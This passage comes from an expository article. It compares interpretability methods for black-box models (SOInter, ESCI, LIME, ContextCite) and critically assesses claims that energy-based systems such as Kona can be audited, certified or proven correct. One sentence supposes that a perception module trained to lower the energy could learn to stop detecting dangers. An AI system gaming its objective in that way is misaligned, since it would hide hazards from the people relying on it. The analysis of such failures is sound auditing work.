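| IMDB (film summaries) | 28 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

SOInter beats LIME on all three datasets, but the linked outputs account for only part of its lead. On the emails, the version that ignores them scores 0.16 higher than LIME, and including them adds another 0.06. On the film summaries, including them makes the result worse, but the classifier there scored only 0.05 against the true labels, so it had learned almost nothing for SOInter to explain.

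Every model explained in these tests was itself an energy-based network. Seyyedsalehi and colleagues chose such networks because they can capture complicated relations between outputs, which makes them hard to explain. But the surrogate energy was trained by the same published method as the classifiers, so it could probably imitate them more easily than it could an unrelated kind of model. The results therefore don't show that SOInter achieves its aim of working on all closed models.

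The conference paper also lists the words that each method selected most often for a tag. For "games", LIME's list consists of numbers and years, while SOInter's includes "games", "software" and "play". This makes SOInter's list more plausible but not more faithful, since a network can learn to rely on dates. The preprint's list for human–computer interaction starts with "interfaces" and "user" but also contains "fish" and "apolipoprotein". The list can't show whether the interpreter made a mistake or the classifier relied on those words.

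### Which prompt sentence led to an answer?

Rezaee and colleagues' method, ESCI, needs only the text that a language model returns. It starts from 20,000 prompts and the model's responses to them. A frozen network turns each sentence into a vector, and a transformer computes one energy for the whole pair. The training loss is like IRED's contrastive loss, but sets each real pair against three kinds of false ones:

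- a prompt with an answer by a person or by another language model, which teaches the energy the model's style;
- part of a prompt with part of a response to a different prompt;
- part of a response with part of a different prompt.

The mismatched parts get 90% of the weight. The third kind also makes energies comparable between prompts, which the interpreter's training relies on.

The interpreter gives each prompt sentence a score m between 0 and 1. For a chosen response sentence y_T, training minimises

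E(x ⊙ m, y_T) − E(x ⊙ (1 − m), y_T) + λ Σ m

where ⊙ multiplies each sentence's vector by its score. The first term favours keeping sentences that fit the response, the second favours leaving out only those that don't, and the third keeps the list short. Every few passes through the data, the program can also send a shortened prompt to the language model and correct the energy with the reply. Rezaee and colleagues say this guards against an interpreter that exploits false regions of low energy, but that it is optional on standard benchmarks.

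After training, the interpreter produces explanations without using the energy. It learned from the energy, which learned from the language model, so its explanations can contain errors from both stages.

For GPT-4o-Mini, a closed model, Rezaee and colleagues checked only whether other language models rated the explanations as sensible. On a set of everyday questions, ESCI's top sentence had one of the judge's two highest scores 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the judge. Any choice passes this test when a prompt has two sentences, and the comparison includes no random baseline.

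The judges may also be wrong. One prompt asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and ends with "Explain like I'm five." GPT-4o-Mini's reply mentions a box of cookies. For one sentence of this reply, ESCI gave the final instruction a score of 0.82, while GPT-4o-Mini, judging its own output, gave it zero. Deleting the instruction and asking again could show which score was more accurate, but the paper reports no removal tests for this model.

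### Removing the sentences marked important

The removal tests used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to write short biographies from lists of facts. The researchers gave each model only the selected sentences, then only the remaining ones, and measured how well the new text preserved the original response sentence. The faithfulness gap is the first result minus the second, and higher is better. They used three measures of preservation: whether the new text logically implies the original sentence, how similar in meaning its closest sentence is to the original, and the probability the model assigns to the original sentence.

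| Method | Implication: Llama / Gemma | Similarity: Llama / Gemma | Probability: Llama / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 / 0.228 | 0.023 / 0.023 | 0.124 / 0.204 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.131 / 0.250 | 0.301 / 0.298 | 0.421 / 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 / 0.180 | 0.240 / 0.247 | 0.725 / 0.725 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 / 0.240 | 0.033 / 0.037 | 0.145 / 0.225 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 / 0.289 | −0.099 / −0.065 | −0.147 / 0.014 |
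| Random sentences | −0.244 / −0.283 | −0.107 / −0.152 | −0.180 / −0.130 |

ESCI's selections are clearly related to what the models wrote. But LIME beats ESCI in all six comparisons, as does asking Gemini which sentences mattered. Rezaee and colleagues reply that the similarity and probability measures favour methods that pick sentences sharing words with the answer, and they treat implication as the best measure. LIME still leads on implication, but by much less. They also write that ESCI beats the models' explanations of themselves, but on implication it beats Llama's and not Gemma's.

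ESCI does better against some methods that can see inside the model. GradientSHAP, a gradient-based variant of SHAP, has an implication gap of 0.160 on Gemma. But on Llama, a version of LIME with access to probabilities reaches 0.149.

The implication measure also has a weakness, because a separate network has to choose between "implies" and "contradicts", with no option for text that does neither. Llama's text still scores 0.512 with ESCI's selected sentences removed. Rezaee and colleagues attribute such scores to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory, but text that never mentions the fact in question could also score near the middle.

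### Cost

ESCI's advantage is speed. Its version of LIME sends 1,000 queries to the language model for each prompt, whereas ESCI sends 20,000 before training and none afterwards. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that the two methods have used the same number of queries after 20 prompts. Training takes about 30 hours on two modest graphics processors, and each trained surrogate works only for its own task.

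The break-even point depends heavily on the limit of 1,000 queries, which the researchers chose. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also fits a linear surrogate to a language model's behaviour when sentences are missing. It assumes that only a few sentences matter for any one statement, and in one example 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences. At 32 queries per prompt, ESCI would need 625 prompts to break even. However, ContextCite needs the probabilities of the response, which a closed model may not provide.

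SOInter likewise explains an input in one pass. Its running time stays constant as the number of features grows, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP take longer. It uses more memory than either. It also needs a separate interpreter for each output, so explaining all 159 tags of the publication records would mean training 159 of them.

### The same outputs for different reasons

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that an explainer can agree with a model for different reasons. They trained L2X to classify handwritten digits while showing its predictor a single pixel, and it was right 96% of the time. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit, but the selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, which the predictor learned to decode. The original model cannot decode L2X's codes, which may be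 why L2X's selections do so badly in SOInter's tests.

SOInter is better protected because its energy has to match the real model's outputs on the selected features, which rules out a private code between the interpreter and the energy. The selected features could still push the real model towards the right answer for a new reason, especially as the model may never have been trained on inputs with nearly everything set to zero. Seyyedsalehi and colleagues acknowledge that zeros can cause problems for a model in which zero has a special meaning.

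Rezaee and colleagues' experiments show that an energy can learn to imitate a model without learning to explain it. They trained one energy only to recognise GPT-4o-Mini's responses as a whole. It picked the sentence that supported a response over a distractor on the same topic 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It had learned the model's style, including openings such as "Okay!". Adding the contrasts between mismatched parts to the training raised its accuracy to 95.4%.

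That is a large improvement, but the test measures how well the method finds the sentence that supports the response, which may not be the sentence that caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the two. In one of the biographies, the prompt gives a baseball player's birth date as 28 March 1969 and Llama writes 28 March 1968. The sentence in the prompt probably led Llama to write the wrong date, even though it contradicts that date. ESCI's contrasts between mismatched parts train the energy to recognise which sentences belong together, whether or not the language model depends on them. Only the optional queries with shortened prompts provide evidence of that dependence. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational rather than causal.

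They also never check the energy directly against the model by removing a sentence and comparing the change in energy with the change in the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do a similar test, removing random sets of sentences and measuring how well the surrogate's scores rank the effects.

LIME has the same problem because it also explains a model by imitating it. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) found that the way LIME samples altered inputs strongly affects the accuracy of its explanations. But LIME's surrogate is a short list of weights that anyone can read, fitted to the input being explained. The energies in SOInter and ESCI are neural networks, so people can't inspect them for mistakes. Neither method's experiments compare it with an otherwise identical surrogate without an energy, so they don't show that the energy itself helps.

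A user who can still query the model can check the interpreter's explanation by running the prompt once with only the selected sentences and once without them. This takes two queries, or a few more to average out randomness. *Selective Explanations* (2024) suggests saving queries by estimating which one-pass explanations are likely to be poor and using the extra computation only on those.

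## Claims that energy-based systems can be audited and certified

If a company uses an AI system to help run a power plant, auditors need to establish what the system did, and regulators or insurers may want assurance in advance about what it will do. Some prominent advocates hold that energy-based models meet these needs much better than language models do.

### LeCun's case for reasoning as optimisation

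Yann LeCun, whose group wrote the 2006 tutorial, thinks reasoning should be a search for the answer with the lowest energy. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that an intelligent machine needs one component to check whether a proposed answer is good and another to search for the best one. A pure language model does no search, and he calls generating many answers and keeping the best-rated one a very primitive form of it.

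In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) also uses a simple calculation to argue against language models. If each token has the same independent probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and no later token can correct the error, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. Both assumptions are doubtful, because some tokens matter far more than others and a model that writes out its reasoning can correct an earlier mistake.

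*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a different design, in which the energy measures how undesirable a state of the world is for the system doing the planning.

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module computes the energy of those states.
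5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the energy, usually by gradient descent, and then carries out the first action.

The energy is the sum of an intrinsic cost, which designers write and training can't change, and a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. Designers could make the intrinsic cost high near a fire, for example, or whenever a robot is holding a dangerous tool.

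Hard-wired costs of this kind would act as guardrails, and they are the best argument that such a system can be audited. In a network that turns observations directly into actions, a rule about fire is spread over millions of weights, if the network has learned it at all. In LeCun's design, the rule is a separate term that people can read, and the planner applies it to every plan before acting. An auditor could review the terms once and then look up how much each contributed to any decision.

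### The claims made for Kona

In January 2026 Logical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, announced a model, Kona 1.0, and named LeCun founding chair of its technical research board. In the press release, LeCun says the company is the first to turn energy-based reasoning into products. The company says it develops AI for uses where behaviour must be "provably correct rather than statistically likely", and that its approach suits sectors that require certification and auditability before deployment.

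Logical Intelligence uses the slogan "Certainty, Not Probability" on its product page, *Kona 1.0*, and promises there that Kona "replaces trust with proof". According to *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), TWiT's AI-generated summary of a September podcast, company executive Patrick Hillmann also claimed that energy-based models give "deterministic and repeatable results" because they always select the outcome with the lowest energy.

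These statements conflate four properties: the same output every time, respect for constraints, a formal proof of correctness, and an explanation that a person can follow. A system can have one without the others. For example, a program that always prints the same invalid Sudoku is repeatable but violates the constraints, and a proof can be sound but too long for anyone to follow.

### The same output every time

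Using an energy doesn't make a program repeatable. Descent on the square-root energy returns +1 or −1 depending on the random start, and Langevin dynamics adds more randomness at every step. Engineers can make either method repeatable by fixing the random numbers. They can do the same for a language model, or have it always choose the most probable token. Small rounding differences between computers can still change the results of both energy-based models and language models.

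Hillmann's reason would be a good one if the program always found the lowest energy and only one answer had it. An exact solver is guaranteed to find the lowest energy, but gradient descent is not. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) describes Kona as editing its answers with "approximate gradient information". A problem with several equally good solutions also has more than one lowest-energy answer. Chen and colleagues present variety as a strength of their Energy-Based Reasoner, which finds different valid answers to the same puzzle on different runs.

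Repeatability is useful to auditors because they can rerun a decision after an accident, if somebody has stored the model, its settings and the random numbers. It doesn't make the decision any better, since rerunning a wrong decision gives the same wrong result.

### Keeping within constraints

Logical Intelligence says that its systems map out what is allowed and then find solutions inside those boundaries. An energy usually does something weaker, which is to make violations costly. Suppose a program chooses the speed v of a pump whose safe limit is 1. Faster pumping earns more money, so the energy contains −v, along with a penalty for exceeding the limit:

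E(v) = −v + λ max(0, v − 1)²

The energy is lowest at v = 1 + 1/(2λ). With λ = 10 the pump runs at 1.05, and with λ = 100 it runs at 1.005. It runs above the limit of 1 for any finite λ, because just above the limit the penalty rises more slowly than the profit.

Removing the square solves this problem. With the penalty λ max(0, v − 1), the lowest point is exactly at 1 for any λ above 1. But if λ is below 1, going faster always lowers the energy. The designer must therefore know the most that a violation could gain, which is easy for this pump and hard for a factory with thousands of interacting parts. The difficulty grows when designers add many constraint energies, since all the other terms can then offset each penalty.

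Sampling makes violations even more likely. If one valid answer has an energy of 0 and a million invalid ones each have an energy of 10, a program that samples from the Gibbs distribution returns the valid answer only 2% of the time. Raising the energy of the invalid answers to 20 increases that to 99.8%.

To rule out a violation completely, engineers have to restrict the search itself, for instance by never letting v exceed 1. They can also restrict models that have no energy, for instance by capping a feed-forward network's output at 1 or setting the probability of forbidden tokens in a language model to zero.

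When the energy is learned, the penalties may be wrong, because training may never have raised the energy of some dangerous configuration. LeCun's hard-wired costs only partly avoid this, because the intrinsic cost takes its input from the perception module and the world model, which are both learned. A term that makes the energy high near a fire has no effect if perception misses the fire. LeCun also allows the energy's gradient to train perception, and a perception module trained only to lower the energy could do so by failing to detect dangers. An auditor would have to check that other training objectives prevent this.

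The intrinsic cost is also less fixed than the word "immutable" suggests, because another module, the configurator, may modulate it to produce different behaviour at different times. An auditor who knew the cost terms but not the configurator's settings could not tell which rules applied when the system acted.

### Proof of correctness

A formal proof is a derivation in a precise language that a program can check line by line. Its validity depends only on the checker and the statement it proves, not on whether a mathematician, a language model or an energy-based model wrote it.

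Logical Intelligence's own results illustrate this. Its proofs come from Aleph, a software agent that coordinates calls to Kona, language models and other tools. Logical Intelligence (2026) reported in May that Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of competition mathematics problems in formal language. It also reported scores of 94% for Aleph and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on VeriSoftBench, which tests the verification of real software. On the Verina benchmark, it reported that Aleph scored 100%, a result Verina's creators confirmed. These impressive scores measure how often a system finds a proof. A proof that passes the checker verifies the software equally well whether it came from Aleph or Gemini.

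A proof also covers only the statement someone chose to prove. Engineers might prove that a control program never sets the pump's speed above 1, but the pump could still burst if the safe limit is 0.8.

An energy can serve as a checker if people can show that it is zero for every valid answer and positive for every invalid one. That is easy for an energy written from the rules of Sudoku. For a large learned network, someone would have to prove that no invalid answer has an energy below the threshold for acceptance. Testing can't establish this, because even one Sudoku with 25 clues has more than 10⁵³ possible fillings, which is too many to check.

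Proving that an answer is the best one is harder. In LeCun's two examples, the checking component might have to decide whether something solves an equation or whether a route is the shortest between cities. A program can check the equation by substitution, but evaluating the energy of one route doesn't rule out a shorter one. He acknowledges that most interesting search problems are intractable, as the traveling salesman problem shows, and that no single search method works for all of them. An energy-based system for a power grid could therefore return a schedule that provably stays within every limit, without anyone knowing how much more it costs than the cheapest one.

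### An explanation a person can follow

Logical Intelligence's most relevant claim about explanation is that Kona can score unfinished reasoning. The company argues that a program that can check a plan only at the end can do little except guess again if the plan fails. It says Kona's energy applies to partial plans and can be used to predict which constraint is broken and which step introduced the contradiction. Such a diagnosis would be very useful to an engineer and would explain why the system rejected a plan.

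The same post says Kona reasons in a sequence of dense vectors in a continuous space, which the model can edit more easily than words. People can't read these vectors directly, just as they can't read the Energy-Based Reasoner's hidden states. The company gives no example of Kona's diagnoses and doesn't describe how it tested them. One test would be to plant a single error in a sound plan and count how often the energy identifies the faulty step. High energy might not mark the error, since in the Energy-Based Reasoner's mazes it marked the correct route.

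An unsigned interview summary, *LLMs Fail Mission-Critical Reliability Due to Black-Box Guessing*, quotes a further claim about Kona, that "you could open it anytime during the training" and see what is happening. Developers can inspect the numbers inside any neural network during training, but they have difficulty working out what the numbers mean. The same difficulty arises with a latent energy-based model. CRAM's learned weights are much easier to interpret, but that is because its energy has a very simple form.

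### What is public about Kona

Nearly everything public about Kona comes from the company, which describes a model that produces a complete reasoning trace at once, gives the trace a single energy, and revises any part of it by approximate gradient steps. The company's posts don't give the formula for the energy, the number of parameters, the training data or the rule for stopping.

The January press release promised pilot programmes in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors by the end of March. TWiT's September summary gave the search for new molecules as a typical use, in which a customer supplies data on stable and unstable molecules and Kona looks for new candidates that fit the same rules. The summary names no customer and reports no pilot results.

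Press coverage has repeated the claims without adding evidence. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board*, writes that Kona keeps its outputs within "certified boundaries", but doesn't identify anyone who certified them. As of December 2026, there appears to be no technical report on Kona and no independent evaluation. LeCun himself has set a stricter standard, telling Manyika that if an advance is not published, "it's not research, because you can fool yourself".

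### What the Sudoku demonstration can show

The company's main evidence is a public demonstration in which Kona and several language models solve hard Sudoku puzzles. According to Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026), Kona had solved 96.2% of them after about a week, in an average of 0.31 seconds each. The language models together had solved 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, had solved 6.9%. Computing time had cost about $4 for Kona's nearly 13,000 solved puzzles and around $11,000 for the language models.

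The company calls this a comparison of architectures and attributes the gap to a structural limit of models that write one token at a time, which more computation or more Sudoku training could not remove. The demonstration can't establish that, because the systems also differed in training. Kona had learned Sudoku, whereas the language models were general-purpose and had no special training for it. (The company says that Kona learned the constraints without seeing solved puzzles, but not how. In a separate experiment it trained the model on solutions with half of the digits hidden.)

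Other work confirms that general language models were bad at Sudoku. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) reports that, without tools, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved none of 1,000 puzzles and three reasoning models solved none of ten. But small transformers trained for Sudoku can do well. *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (2026) describes a transformer with 6.8 million parameters that fills in a board, erases some of its digits and tries again. After training on about 2.3 million puzzles, it solved 97.5% of 1,000 hard ones it hadn't been trained on. Kona was tested on different puzzles, so the two scores don't show which model is better. They suggest that training for the task and the ability to revise an answer explain much of the gap between Kona and the general language models. This transformer doesn't write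 one token at a time, so its score doesn't show how well a language model trained for Sudoku would do.

The company also turned off code execution, because a language model could otherwise have written a short program to solve the puzzles by trial and error. This restriction is reasonable in a test of unaided reasoning, but a customer who needs an audit would be better off with the short program, since people can read all of it and it never returns an invalid board.

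Kona failed on 3.8% of the puzzles, or roughly 500. The company doesn't say whether Kona returned wrong boards or ran out of time. This matters for certification because a system that stops and reports failure is much safer than one that presents a wrong answer as right. If Kona did return wrong boards, and Hillmann is right that energy-based models always select the lowest energy, the problem is worse, because the model must have given a wrong board an energy no higher than the solution's.

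Even a perfect score on Sudoku would show little about power plants. Hoover and colleagues warn against using "trivially solvable benchmarks" such as Sudoku to test whether reasoning methods scale, even though their own model did well on them. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gets the rules by counting which digits occur together in 1,000 solved puzzles. This gives 7,290 forbidden combinations, one per digit for each of the 810 pairs of squares that CRAM also found. A search based on these rules solved 422,759 of the 422,786 puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme within its time limit, and the other 27 when given more time.

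Logical Intelligence argues that an architecture that can't solve Sudoku won't be able to supervise industrial control systems. Even if that is true, solving Sudoku doesn't show that an architecture can supervise them, because an energy with one hand-set number solves Sudoku perfectly and no one would use it to run a refinery. Sudoku has complete, fixed rules, exact clues, and an answer anyone can check in a minute, while an industrial plant has faulty sensors and its engineers may not have thought of every rule. A more informative trial would be to run Kona on a plant simulator with some faulty readings and count how often it approves an unsafe action.
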